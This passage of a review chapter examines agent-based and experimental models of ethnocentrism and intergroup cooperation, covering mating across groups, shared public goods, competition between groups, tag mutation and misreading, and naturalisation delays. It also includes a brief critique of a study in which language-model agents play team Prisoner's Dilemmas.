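In the models described so far, an ethnocentric agent loses little or nothing by refusing to help outsiders, but it would lose something if outsiders were also possible mates. Mouri and Shultz (2015), in *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*, added this possibility to a grid model with four tags. Each quarter of the grid starts with 48 agents that share one tag and have random strategies. Agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with all eight surrounding neighbours. Receiving help raises an agent's reproductive potential by 10 percentage points, and giving help lowers it by 1 to 10 points.

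Each agent then pairs with a random neighbour. If at least one of the two is willing to help the other, they have a child with a probability equal to the average of their reproductive potentials. The child inherits its behaviour towards the in-group and its behaviour towards the out-group each from a randomly chosen parent. Requiring both partners to be willing gave similar results, except that selfish agents soon died out.

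Universal cooperators dominated when the cost of helping (c) was less than 40% of the benefit (b), and ethnocentric agents dominated at 40% and above. Under the rule r × b > c, this is as if an agent that refused an outsider lost between 0.3 and 0.4 of a later act of help (r), compared with roughly 0.17 on the standard grid. The comparison is approximate because the two grids differ in other ways.

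The mating rule could give universal cooperators their advantage in two ways. First, a universal cooperator can mate with any neighbour, whereas two ethnocentric agents of different colours never have a child together. Second, a universal cooperator's help to a mate partly benefits their child. If an agent gives up c of its own reproductive potential to add b to its eventual mate's, the pair's average rises by (b − c)/2. But a universal cooperator helps up to eight neighbours and mates with only one at a time, so most of its help does not benefit its own child. This may be why the advantage disappears when c is large.

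Mouri and Shultz tested which part of the rule mattered by removing one part at a time. They let agents clone themselves, allowed mating only within groups, or let agents mate with a random neighbour whether or not either was willing to help. Universal cooperators did not dominate in any version, at any cost of helping. In this model, contact and mixed offspring are therefore not enough for them to dominate, and refusing to help must also reduce an agent's chance of finding a mate.

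The outcome depended on how the model classified mixed offspring. Universal cooperators won at low costs of cooperation if a child took one parent's tag, or if it had a blended tag and counted as in-group only to others with the same mixture. But if sharing part of one's ancestry was enough to be in-group, ethnocentric agents dominated at every cost except the two highest, where selfish agents were most common. Borders between groups almost vanished in this version, so an ethnocentric agent has hardly any outsiders left to refuse and may behave much like a universal cooperator.

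Mouri and Shultz also conclude that universal cooperation needs high local diversity. The number of borders between groups correlated with the share of universal cooperators at 0.76 when children took one parent's tag and at 0.51 when mixed children formed their own groups. But these correlations pool runs at all ten costs, and Mouri and Shultz did not set diversity independently. They acknowledge that the direction of cause is hard to determine, since universal cooperators mate across borders and so help create mixed neighbourhoods. Diversity is still a plausible requirement, because an agent with no outsiders nearby loses no mates by refusing them.

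The paper's claim that universal cooperation wins here without lowering the overall level of cooperation is less well supported. It rests on comparing runs where cooperating costs 20% of the benefit, in which universal cooperators dominate, with runs where it costs 60%, in which ethnocentric agents do. Agents cooperated more at the lower cost, but cooperation fell as the cost rose in every version of the model, whichever strategy dominated. Across all costs together, the version that allowed mating only within groups produced the most cooperation, and ethnocentric agents dominated it.

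## Repeated meetings between members of different groups

In Mouri and Shultz's model, an agent that refuses outsiders loses possible mates. Even without mating, outsiders could impose a similar loss on the agent if they met it often, knew how it had behaved and had something to withhold from it.

Letting agents reciprocate with outsiders is not enough to make cooperation with everyone common. In *Implications of Reciprocity in the Evolution of Ethnocentrism and Cooperation*, Feng gave agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid a third option besides helping and refusing, which was to copy what the partner does in the same encounter. After 2,000 rounds the grid held on average 781 agents that helped their in-group and refused outsiders, 402 that helped their in-group and copied outsiders, and 262 that helped everyone unconditionally. Agents that copied everyone regardless of tag never became common.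 Copying protects agents from exploitation by outsiders, but under Feng's rules neither agent helps when both copy, so two copiers from different groups gain nothing from each other even though each would return the other's help.

### Rewards for paying into a shared good

In Gross and colleagues' model of two groups of four, outsiders do have a stake in how an agent behaves, because they share in the common fund. If every agent pays into its own group's fund, each gets back 2 units for the 1 it paid in, a gain of 1. If everyone pays into the common fund, each gets back 3 units, a gain of 2. If one group pays into the common fund and the other into its own, members of the first get back 1.5 units each and members of the second get back 3.5, because the second group draws on both funds.

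Free-riders receive as much from the funds as the contributors in their group, so every contributor is 1 unit behind them. It can catch up only in the second stage, through paired help that costs c_h = 1 and gives the partner a benefit b_h. Universalists help each other across group lines and parochial contributors help each other within their group, so a contributor gains b_h − c_h, on average, for each meeting with its own kind. If c is the cost of contributing, a contributor does better than a free-rider when the share of its own kind among the agents it meets exceeds

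c/(b_h − c_h).

At b_h = 2 the threshold is 100%, so below that benefit no number of contributors can make contributing pay.

The boundary fluidity p is the probability that an agent's partner comes from its own group. Agents meet only their in-group at p = 1 and meet both groups equally often at p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, a universalist needs enough universalists in the whole population. A parochial contributor gets nothing from its meetings with outsiders, which are half the total, so the share it needs within its own group is twice what it is at p = 1.

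| Benefit of paired help, b_h | p = 1: own kind needed in the group | p = 0.5: universalists needed in the population | p = 0.5: parochial contributors needed in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 67% | 67% | impossible |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 100%, only to break even |
| 7 | 17% | 17% | 33% |

The last column follows from Gross and colleagues' payoff formula, which multiplies a parochial contributor's rewards by p. Their text gives parochial contributors the same threshold at p = 0.5 as at p = 1, which is inconsistent with the formula.

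The table shows why fluid boundaries lead to free-riding when rewards are weak. At b_h = 2.5 and p = 1, four parochial contributors in one group always meet each other, and each earns 1.5 units from the paired help, more than the 1 unit it contributed. At p = 0.5, each earns only 0.75 and would do better by keeping its unit. Universalists could still earn back their contributions, but only if six of the eight agents were universalists at once. In Gross and colleagues' simulations, agents change strategy one at a time, mostly by copying successful agents from either group and once in 10,000 times at random. A population of free-riders is therefore unlikely to reach six universalists, and parochial cooperation, which needs only one group, is no longer an alternative.

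At b_h = 7, a few contributors are enough for cooperation to spread. When p = 1, two parochial contributors in the same group meet each other a third of the time and earn 2 units each, and parochial cooperation spreads. When p = 0.5, they would only break even, whereas three universalists, two in one group and one in the other, earn at least 1.5 units each. Universalists also earn more than a group's parochial contributors once there are more universalists in the whole population than parochial contributors in that group. Because a group has four members, five universalists out of eight are always enough, and the simulations at these settings end with universal cooperation.

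With solid boundaries the contest goes the other way, because outsiders can't reward anyone. Suppose one group consists entirely of universalists and a share x of the other are parochial contributors. Members of both groups draw equally on the common fund. The universalists receive b_h − c_h from helping each other, and the parochial contributors receive x times that amount plus x times the yield of their own fund, b_CG. Parochial contributors are therefore ahead when

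x > (b_h − c_h)/(b_h − c_h + b_CG).

With b_CG = 2, x must exceed one half when b_h = 3 and three quarters when b_h = 7. More valuable help therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for parochial contributors to displace an established group of universalists.

These results depend on contributors also being willing to help others. Gross and colleagues ran further simulations with agents that contribute to a fund but never help anyone. These agents keep the payoff that helpers give up, so they spread among the contributors. Fewer helpers are then left to reward anyone, and free-riders can take over. Cooperation survived only when helpers could recognise such agents and refuse to help them. The mechanism therefore requires agents to know which fund a stranger from another group contributed to and whether that stranger helped its last partner.

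### How people behave when they meet the other group

Gross and colleagues tested the model with 336 people in 42 sets of two groups. Participants made the same two decisions in each of 20 rounds, playing for real money. Helping cost 1 unit and gave the partner 3. In half of the sets, participants met only members of their own group in the second stage. In the other half, they were equally likely to meet a member of either group. Before deciding whether to help, participants saw their partner's group and contribution and, from the second round on, whether the partner had helped somebody in the previous round.

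The fitted probability of paying into the common fund was 52% when participants met only their own group and 73% when they met both groups. The probability of paying into their own group's fund fell from 37% to 20%, and free-riding did not change noticeably. Participants who met only their own group rewarded both kinds of contributor about equally, while those who met both groups favoured universalists, who paid into the common fund. Gross and colleagues reanalysed the sets with mixed meetings and found that people helped outsiders as much as their own group, and that outsiders rewarded universalists more strongly than parochial contributors, who paid into their own group's fund.

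The groups dealt with each other repeatedly, but participants could not recognise a particular partner from one round to the next, and no two participants were each other's helper and receiver in the same round. The rewards therefore came from third parties who knew how a stranger had recently behaved.

The experiment supports the model's claim about contact, since the groups differed only in whom they met. But contact was not the only source of universal contributions. Over half of the choices were universal even when outsiders could not reward them, far more than in the simulations. Participants who were more generous in a separate test also paid into the common fund more often under both conditions. Contact seems to have strengthened a tendency that many participants already had. The participants were also strangers whom the experimenters had just sorted into two groups at random, so they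 had no existing group loyalties to overcome.

Participants in this experiment could not choose whom they met. People who can choose might avoid outsiders, and then contact would never become frequent enough. In *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation*, Gross, Götz and colleagues (2025) tested this with 366 people in pairs of three-person groups. Some participants could reward only members of their own group, some could reward only members of the other group, and the rest chose each round which group their partner would come from. Each unit paid into the group fund returned 0.5 to each of the group's three members, and each unit paid into the common fund returned 0.3 to each of the six people in the two groups.

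As the researchers had predicted, participants who could choose preferred their own group, and met an outsider only 37% of the time. Payments into the common fund still rose over the rounds under free choice, and fell when participants met only their own group. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that, because of this preference, free choice would produce as little universal cooperation as a ban on outside meetings. Participants who sought out outsiders rewarded universalists more selectively than participants who had no choice. They were often universalists themselves, and they were more likely to choose an outsider when the other group was paying more into its own fund than their group was. When asked, participants most often explained such choices as an attempt to encourage the other group to cooperate more widely.

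From the observed choices, the researchers calculated that a consistent universalist would earn 0.3 units more per round in paired help than a consistent parochial contributor. But the universalist gets back 0.2 units less from its own contribution, because the common fund returns 0.3 to it and the group fund returns 0.5. Universal contributions therefore earned the most, but only by about 0.1 units a round. If participants had chosen outsiders somewhat less often, or cared less about what outsiders had contributed, parochial contributions might have earned as much. The researchers did not run the game without rewards, so the experiment cannot show how much of the universal cooperation would have occurred without them.

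### Many small groups

With two equal groups, agents at p = 0.5 meet their own group about as often as they would by chance. With eight groups, they meet it about four times as often as they would by chance, so the population is much more segregated. Gross and colleagues therefore let p fall as low as 0 when they simulated larger populations.

One set of simulations split 128 agents into between 2 and 32 groups. Parochial cooperation increased with the number of groups, and each additional group lowered the share of universalists by 1.2%. This is probably because parochial cooperation needs fewer contributors when groups are smaller, while universal cooperation does not. At b_h = 3 and p = 1, just over half a group must be parochial before parochial contributions yield a net benefit, which is about 33 agents in a group of 64 and three in a group of four. Universalists at fluid boundaries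 need about half of all 128 agents however the population is divided. Some small groups will therefore reach their threshold by chance. This would also explain why parochial cooperation withstood free-riders at lower values of b_h in populations split into many groups.

In the other set, there were always eight groups, each with 4 to 64 members. Group funds disappeared as groups grew, and universal cooperation became more common even with fairly solid boundaries. This finding is less secure because the larger populations may not have settled. Only one agent changed its strategy at each step, and the runs stopped after 2,000 steps at most, so an agent could revise its strategy about sixty times in the smallest population (32 members) but only about four times in the largest (512 members).

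Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, modelled the opposite extreme, in which individuals help each other in pairs only within their own group. If there are *a* local groups and one whole group switches from the global fund to its own, its members lose only their share of the global yield from their own contributions. With a global yield b_g and a local yield b_l per contribution, the group gains by switching when b_l > b_g/a. With five groups and a global fund that yields 5 units, a group gains by switching to any local fund that yields more than 1. In both models, fragmentation therefore favours the smaller public good.

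The same reasoning applies to Gross and colleagues' two groups. A group that switches from the common fund to its own gains half a unit per member, because it receives 2 from its own fund and gives up 1.5 from the common one. If all help is local, as Schnell and Muthukrishna assume, the group loses nothing else. If outsiders reward only universalists, the group also loses (1 − p)(b_h − c_h) per member in help. At b_h = 3, this loss exceeds half a unit when more than a quarter of meetings are with outsiders, and at p = 0.5 each member loses half a unit overall by switching. At these payoffs, contact well below an even mix is therefore enough to deter a whole group from switching.

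Schnell and Muthukrishna doubt that people meet outsiders often enough for universal contributions to hold up. They calculate that local contributors can displace global ones when only about a quarter of the local contributors' paired meetings are with like-minded agents. In the experiment with free choice, 37% of meetings were with outsiders, which suggests that universal contributions can hold up without people meeting outsiders more often than insiders. But the experiment was a favourable case, with two groups of three students in a laboratory, where a participant could reach the other group by clicking a button. In a population of many villages or firms, an agent may meet few members of any particular group and may not find out which fund a stranger paid into.

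### Repeated meetings and rivalry between groups

A group that switches to its own fund ends up ahead of the group that did not switch, even if switching lowers its own payoff. Its members get back 3.5 units from the funds, while members of the other group get back 1.5. This lead makes little difference to agents that care only about their own payoffs, but it matters if the richer group can displace the poorer one.

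*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) combines repeated interaction within groups with competition between groups. It simulates populations of 40 groups of 24 agents. Two agents each receive 1 unit. The first passes any part of its unit to the second, and the second then passes back any part of its own. Each transfer is doubled on the way. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. An escalating agent returns more than it received where it can, and a de-escalating agent returns less. Efferson and colleagues use the term ambiguous reciprocity for a strategy that answers small transfers with larger ones and large transfers with smaller ones.

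Repeated meetings alone did not sustain cooperation in these simulations, even when partners within a group played a hundred times. Escalating agents spread at first, and soon nearly everyone transferred the full unit. Agents that escalated a little then behaved the same as those that escalated a lot, so selection no longer kept escalation at a level that resisted invasion. Once the population had drifted, ambiguous agents could invade it, and de-escalating agents then replaced them. Cooperation lasted only in simulations that excluded ambiguous strategies from the start.

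Competition between groups alone also did not reliably produce cooperation within them. In this scenario, paired groups sometimes competed, and the one with more resources tended to win and replace the other. Cooperation within groups evolved only if few agents migrated, small differences in resources were enough to decide the contest, and migration took place before the game, so that the gains stayed in the group that had produced them.

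When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated interactions with competition between groups, cooperation within groups often rose far above the sum of what each had achieved alone, which they call "super-additive" cooperation. Groups that had begun to lose their cooperative members also tended to lose contests, which offset the decline in cooperation. This happened even though only 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups. Agents evolved low opening transfers and de-escalating responses towards outsiders, so competition preserved cooperation within groups but did not extend it beyond them.

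Outsiders fare badly because each agent plays only one game with a member of the group paired with its own, and the two never meet again, so no later help makes up for what the agent gives. A transfer of 1 unit takes 1 from the agent's group and adds 2 to the other group, a potential rival, which shifts relative resources by 3 units. Even so, agents did not evolve to refuse outsiders entirely. Efferson and colleagues suggest that large transfers from outsiders had become so rare that responses to them were under little selection and drifted to intermediate values. The remaining generosity is thus partly an accident, unlike the help that Gross and colleagues' universalists give to outsiders, which earns them help in return.

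To compare the model with human behaviour, Efferson and colleagues had members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the same game once, anonymously. Each player received five Kina, about half a high daily wage for informal labour, and knew nothing about the partner except their group. The odds of a higher opening transfer were about six times greater when the partner belonged to the player's own group. Second movers stated how they would respond to every possible transfer. They raised the amounts when responding to their own group and lowered them when responding to outsiders, a pattern that only the combined model had reliably produced.

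The close match is limited evidence for the evolutionary history, because people could learn the same habits during their lives from dealing often with neighbours and seldom with strangers. The two groups live about 30 km apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them, so the experiment did not measure the effect of present rivalry. It also provides little evidence about frequent contact, since each pair played once.

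### Why the two models disagree

| | Gross and colleagues | Efferson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with outsiders | Recur throughout, as often as p allows | One game per generation |
| What an agent knows about an outsider | Which fund it paid into | Its group and its transfer in the current game |
| Good shared by both groups | Yes | None |
| Success of a group | Agents copy successful individuals from either group | The richer group tends to replace the poorer one |
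| Strategies | Three fixed types in the main analysis | Any opening transfer and many kinds of response |

In the inequality r × b > c, Efferson and colleagues set r to zero for out-group games, because refusing an outsider never reduces the help an agent gets later. Agents play these games only once in every version of the model that includes them, including the combined one. The results therefore leave open whether competition would also undermine repeated dealings between groups. When Gross and colleagues also confine repeated rewards to the in-group, at p = 1, they get parochial cooperation too. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from whether the researchers let meetings repeat only within groups or also between them.

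The lack of a common fund in Efferson and colleagues' model also matters. An agent there can help an outsider only by a private gift, so members of the other group have no reason to judge it by how it treats its own group. In Gross and colleagues' model, outsiders benefit from every contribution to the common fund, whoever makes it, so they have a reason to reward contributors.

Competition would probably make universal cooperation harder in Gross and colleagues' model, because a payment into the common fund benefits a rival as much as one's own group, while a payment into the group fund benefits only one's own group. If the group with more resources took over the other, a parochial group that earned 3.5 units from the funds would tend to defeat a universalist group that earned 1.5. Equal contact in the paired stage would not close that gap, since each group would then receive help only from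 its own kind. Neither team simulated this case. De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization*, argue similarly that scarce resources push groups towards competition and exploitation, while trade or a common enemy pushes them towards cooperation. In their account, repeated contact allows either kind of dependence to shape relations between groups, so more contact between groups fighting over the same resource need not make them cooperate.

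One experiment combines repeated play across groups with rivalry, although its players are AI agents and it has no common fund. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) had two teams of three agents play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. All six agents in a tournament ran on the same small open-weight language model. In one condition, every agent played every other and tried to maximise its own score. In another, agents played only members of the other team and tried to maximise their team's score. In the combined condition, agents played both teammates and members of the other team, and pursued both goals.

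| Model | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The figures are the shares of moves that were cooperative. The combination raised cooperation in two of the three models, mostly in matches between teammates. This fits Efferson and colleagues' pattern, even though the agents could play several rounds with members of the other team.

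However, the test is weak. The condition with rivalry alone had no matches between teammates, so adding these matches could account for part of the increase. The instructions also differed between conditions. An agent told to maximise its team's score should always cooperate with a teammate, because the team earns 6 points in a round when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. This reasoning does not favour cooperating with the other team, because any points an agent gives its opponent go to the rival team.

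## Group markers that change, mislead or can be acquired

In nearly all the models so far, an agent inherits its tag from a parent and keeps it for life, and every other agent reads it correctly. The tag is useful because it predicts kinship on Hammond and Axelrod's grid and can predict a partner's behavior elsewhere. When it predicts these things less well, agents that use it to decide whom to help refuse partners who would have helped them and help partners who will not. Ethnocentric agents then lose their advantage, but universal cooperators replace them only if something other than the tag, such as living among relatives, sustains cooperation.

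### Tags that mutate

Hammond and Axelrod halved and doubled the mutation rate of all inherited traits. Ethnocentric agents made up 83% of the population at a rate of 0.25%, 76% at the standard 0.5%, and 67% at 1%. Most of this fall probably comes from mutations in strategy rather than from less reliable tags. Even at the 1% rate, parent and child share a tag 99% of the time. But an ethnocentric parent has a child with a different strategy about once in 200 births at the lowest rate and once in 50 at the highest. Almost all such children are either selfish or universal cooperators, in roughly equal numbers.

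A cleaner test raises only the tag's mutation rate and keeps the strategies' rate at 0.5%. Ethnocentric agents then keep their lead over universal cooperators until about 30% of children differ in colour from their parent. At that rate, two siblings share a colour only 52% of the time, so an ethnocentric agent refuses to help nearly half of its siblings. Colour still carries some information, since two unrelated agents share one about a quarter of the time. A universal cooperator wastes more help on strangers but refuses none of its relatives.

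When the rate rises further, to 50%, a child is as likely to differ from its parent in colour as to match it. At 60%, traitorous agents, which help only other colours, overtake ethnocentric ones. Because there are four colours, a child's colour carries no information about descent at 75%. At 90%, traitorous agents outnumber universal cooperators too, because they help nine in ten of their own children. No real lineage inherits a marker like this, but the runs show that ethnocentric agents succeed because colour is linked to family.

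At the standard cost of helping, cooperation should survive even if tags carry no information, because the grid then works like one without tags. When Hammond and Axelrod doubled that cost, most cooperation disappeared if agents could not see tags, so at the higher cost unreliable tags would probably end cooperation instead of extending it to other groups.

### Tags that agents misread

Neighbours can also misread a tag that an agent has inherited faithfully. Hammond and Axelrod gave agents a 10% chance of misreading whether a neighbour shared their colour, and more than two thirds of the population still evolved to be ethnocentric. Misreading at this rate reduces cooperation only slightly. If every agent were ethnocentric and a fifth of all links joined agents of different colours, it would lower the share of cooperative acts from 80% to 74%.

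In a harsher version of the test, ethnocentric agents mistake some in-group members for outsiders but never mistake outsiders for in-group members. Universal cooperators take over only when ethnocentric agents refuse to cooperate with about half of their in-group.

A rough calculation shows why favouritism tolerates so much error. Let e be the share of in-group partners that an ethnocentric agent refuses by mistake. Two relatives who fail to help each other each lose b − c, or 2 points, so errors cost 2e points per in-group link. On an out-group link, refusal saves the agent 1 point and also denies 3 points to a rival for the same empty squares, a difference of 4. With 80% of links in-group and 20% out-group, the two effects balance when

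0.8 × 2e = 0.2 × 4,

which gives e = 0.5, the value in the simulation. If the agent's own saving of 1 point were all that counted, the balance would come at one error in eight. The close match is partly luck, because the shares of links change as strategies spread. Still, the calculation suggests that competition for space makes ethnocentric agents so hard to displace. It also fits the test with mutating tags, where universal cooperators took over once ethnocentric agents were refusing 30% of their children and about half of their siblings.

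Total cooperation probably falls and then recovers as errors in reading tags become more common. A population of ethnocentric agents that refused to help 40% of their in-group would help in only 48% of meetings. Once universal cooperators replace them, errors no longer affect cooperation, because universal cooperators ignore tags.

### Agents that cannot see their own tag

An agent in these models favours its in-group by comparing its partner's tag with its own. McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011) removed this ability in *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*. Each of their agents carries a tag and a list of which tags to help. An agent might, for example, help everyone except those with tag 3. It does not know its own tag, so it cannot follow a rule such as "help those like me". With four tags, only one of the 16 possible lists makes an agent with a given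 tag ethnocentric.

McAvity and colleagues placed these agents on a full 200 by 200 grid, where each plays the donation game with its eight neighbours. In the main version, the agent with the highest payoff in each neighbourhood fills the square with a copy of itself. Ethnocentric agents became the most common kind even though agents do not know their own tags. A child inherits its tag and list together, so members of a red family whose list has them help red agents will help one another.

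When the cost of helping was below a quarter of the benefit, about 90% of acts were cooperative whether there were one, two, four or eight tags. With a mutation rate of 0.1% per trait, cooperation collapsed at a cost of about 25% of the benefit with one tag, 40% with two and 50% with four or eight. With eight tags, about 10% of acts remained cooperative even beyond that point. More tags help because selfish agents first wipe out the helpers who share their tag, and are then left next to ethnocentric agents with other tags, who give them nothing. Nearly all the cooperation that more tags protect in this model is within groups.

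Without mutation, some runs with a high cost of helping ended with two colours in an interwoven pattern, in which agents helped the other colour and refused to help their own. Cooperation between groups was high, but overall cooperation was lower than among ethnocentric agents. The pattern lasted only when all squares were updated at the same time, so McAvity and colleagues regard it as an artefact of the update rule.

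They then let agents fail to recognise a partner's tag. An agent recognises it with probability ρ and otherwise guesses one of the m tags at random. If all agents have the same tag and are ethnocentric, the share of cooperative acts is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m.

With four tags and ρ = 0.5, agents that help only their own tag would help a same-tag partner 62.5% of the time. They would also help a partner with a different tag 12.5% of the time, when they wrongly guessed that the partner shared their tag. When agents could not recognise tags at all and helping cost a tenth of the benefit, about 75% of acts were cooperative. Most agents' lists then included three of the four tags as ones to help, which is much broader than ethnocentric cooperation. When helping cost 60% of the benefit, no agents helped.

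Imperfect recognition raised cooperation when the cost of helping was high. With four tags and a cost of half the benefit, cooperation was highest at ρ = 0.6 and close to zero with perfect recognition. McAvity and colleagues also made ρ an inherited trait that could mutate. It evolved to about 0.5 when the cost was half the benefit, with 40% of acts cooperative, and to 0.4 when the cost was 60% of the benefit, with 25% cooperative. At lower costs it settled between 0.7 and 0.8, below the level that would have produced the most cooperation. An agent that sometimes misreads its neighbours gains inside a cluster by failing to help them, but loses at the border by helping outsiders who refuse to help it. Recognition evolves to the point where these two effects balance.

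This help to outsiders is a by-product of agents cheating their own group, and it depends on the update rule. When squares changed occupants one at a time and agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, near-perfect recognition evolved whenever the cost of cooperating was below 70% of the benefit, and cooperation was highest when recognition was perfect.

### How closely tag and strategy must stay together

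McAvity and colleagues' agents succeed because tag and strategy pass from parent to child together. A free-rider can break this connection by keeping the tag but not helping. Several models have been used to study how often this can happen before tag-based helping disappears. Agents in these models help either those who share their tag or nobody, so the alternative to favouritism is general refusal rather than universal cooperation.

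Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, studied a population in which anyone can meet anyone and helpers help only agents with their own tag. If everyone is a red helper, a red free-rider eventually appears, earns more and takes over. Cooperation then disappears until a mutation turns a free-rider into a blue helper. While it is the only blue agent, it earns the same as everyone else because it has nobody to help. If a second blue helper appears by chance, the two help each other, do better than the red free-riders, and spread until a blue free-rider appears. Traulsen and Nowak compare the tag to a secret handshake that helpers must replace each time free-riders learn it.

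Let u be the rate at which agents change their strategy but keep their tag, and v the rate at which they change both at once. Helpers are more common than free-riders, averaged over time, when

b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

When agents change only their strategy, some become free-riders who can exploit the helpers around them, whereas changing strategy and marker together lets helpers escape. How strict the condition is depends on how agents acquire the two traits.

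| How agents acquire tag and strategy | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Separate genes, with L sites for the tag and a mutation rate μ per site | b/c > 1 + 2(1 − μ)/(μL) | about 201 for L = 10 and μ = 0.1% |
| One gene, in which L of the n sites for strategy also affect the tag | b/c > (2n − L)/L | 3 if half the sites overlap, 1 if all do |
| Learning, with every combination of K tags and two strategies equally easy to adopt | b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1) | 3 for two tags, 1.67 for four, 1.29 for eight |

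The condition for learning comes from comparing the total payoffs of helpers and free-riders. Players who share a tag earn the usual payoffs of the donation game. When their tags differ, only helpers who meet other helpers earn anything. Players with different tags meet K − 1 times as often as players with the same tag. Weighted by these frequencies, the payoffs add up to K(b − c) − c for helpers and b for free-riders, so helpers earn more when b/c exceeds (K + 1)/(K − 1).

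With separate genes, help based on tags is practically impossible in a mixed population because the benefit would have to be hundreds of times the cost. With learning and many tags to choose from, the benefit only has to be slightly greater than the cost. The formulas assume rare mutation and weak selection, and Traulsen and Nowak's simulations show that more frequent mutation makes the requirement stricter. Even where the condition holds, cooperation comes in waves, and at any moment most agents may be refusing to help.

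The requirement reverses when the population has spatial structure. *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (Jansen and van Baalen, 2006) models such a population, in which agents inherit tags and strategies separately. As McAvity and colleagues summarise it, cooperation is high and fairly stable provided that tag and strategy do not always pass on together, and it rises with the number of tags. Traulsen and Nowak add that many tags can exist side by side in this model, whereas their own analysis considers only two at a time. A plausible reason for the reversal is that neighbours in a structured population are already likely to be relatives, so helpers do not need a new tag to find one another. A looser link lets helpers take on new tags and keeps many tags in circulation, so a free-rider with one tag soon runs out of neighbours to exploit.

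Hales's *Change Your Tags Fast!* compares earlier tag models and concludes that high cooperation generally requires tags to mutate faster than strategies, so that a cooperative group can spread to new tags before free-riders ruin it. This seems to contradict the finding that fast tag mutation weakens ethnocentric agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid. On that grid, however, agents live beside their relatives whatever their colour, so they gain little by changing tags to escape free-riders, and they lose help from relatives whose tags no longer match.

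Tags can also lose their value by becoming too common. *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* (Scott, Grafen and West, 2022) starts from the biologist Ross Crozier's argument that agents with a common tag meet their match more often and receive more help, so the tag spreads until everyone has it and it no longer distinguishes anyone. In the paper's model, an agent that meets a partner with a different tag can leave and look for another, with probability α. If agents can search without limit (α = 1) and at no cost, those with rare tags get as much help as everyone else.

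Rare tags then gain an advantage, because two agents that share a rare tag are more likely to be related than two that share a common one. Selection stops favouring help between holders of a common tag, and free-riders spread among them. Rare tags keep their helpers and become more common until they lose this advantage. Scott and colleagues found that when agents could search for partners without limit or loss of fitness, a variety of tags persisted wherever kin selection favoured helping by tag at all. This range of conditions shrank as searching became harder or reduced fitness more. Cooperation survives in this model, but search stabilises favouritism by making it easier for agents to avoid outsiders.

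### Membership that newcomers acquire

A tag need not come from a parent. Jeong, Hadzibeganovic and Yu (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation in multi-agent systems with time-varying tags*, modelled a population with two tags, "new" and "approved". Every agent enters as new and becomes approved after staying longer than a set number of rounds, τ. The researchers intend this as a simple picture of naturalisation.

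The agents fill a 200 by 200 grid and play the donation game with their four neighbours, with b = 1. After each round, an agent picks a random neighbour and may copy its strategy if that neighbour earned more. An agent's chance of dying starts at 0.05% a round. It rises by 0.08 percentage points after any round in which the agent earns less than 2.7, and falls after any other round. An agent needs at least three helpful neighbours to earn 2.7. When an agent dies, a newcomer with a random strategy takes its place.

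Besides the four standard strategies, agents can help only newcomers or only approved members. Jeong and colleagues call the latter strategy altrocentric. An altrocentric agent helps all approved members of any origin and refuses all newcomers, even while it is a newcomer itself.

| Delay before approval | Cost below 7.3% of the benefit | Cost from 7.3% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Short (around 5 rounds) | ethnocentric agents dominate | selfish agents dominate |
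| Intermediate (about 20 to 39 rounds) | altrocentric agents dominate | altrocentric agents dominate |
| Very long | altrocentric, traitorous and selfish agents coexist | altrocentric, traitorous and selfish agents coexist |

Above 10%, selfish agents took over. Without the two additional strategies, cooperation depended on ethnocentric agents and lasted only at short delays and costs below 7.3%. Jeong and colleagues measure cooperation as the share of links on which both neighbours help. By that measure, total cooperation survived where altrocentric agents won and peaked at intermediate delays and costs just above 7.3%.

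Altrocentric clusters grow where ethnocentric ones shrink because newcomers help the approved agents in them. Consider a square block of approved agents surrounded by newcomers with the same strategy. An approved ethnocentric agent at a corner has only two neighbours with its own tag and earns 2(1 − c), which is never enough to sustain it. It tends to die before the newcomers beside it are approved, unless the delay is short. An approved altrocentric agent there receives help from all four neighbours but helps only the two approved ones, so it earns 4 − 2c. A newcomer with one approved neighbour helps it without return and earns −c until its own approval, after which other agents start to help it.

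The delay therefore cannot be too long. Under these rules, a newcomer that never earns enough has about an 84% chance of surviving 20 rounds, 52% of surviving 39, and less than 2% of surviving 100. Jeong and colleagues varied the penalty and confirmed that the best delay is shorter when struggling agents die faster.

Without a delay, however, every agent has the approved tag, so altrocentric agents help everybody and selfish agents exploit them. A delay gives newcomers time to copy their neighbours. Each round, a newcomer has a one-in-four chance of comparing itself with a given neighbour. If the newcomer earns nothing and the neighbour is a thriving member on the edge of a block, the newcomer then copies it with a probability of about 0.84 at a cost of 10%. A newcomer with one such neighbour that copies nobody else has about a 30% chance of keeping its original strategy after five rounds,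 and a 1% chance after 20. The approved tag then predicts behaviour but not descent.

The model gives less support to Jeong and colleagues' advice on naturalisation policy. Altrocentric agents win only when the cost of cooperating is at most a tenth of the benefit. The cost is a third of the benefit on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, but the figures are not directly comparable because agents here copy one another instead of breeding. Newcomers are also rare once cooperation is established. If nearly all agents have reached the minimum death rate of 0.01% a round, a delay of 26 rounds leaves about one agent in 400 waiting for approval. Refusing newcomers hardly lowers total cooperation at that level, but it would lower it much more in a population where a large share of agents had just arrived.

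## How much difference an agent tolerates

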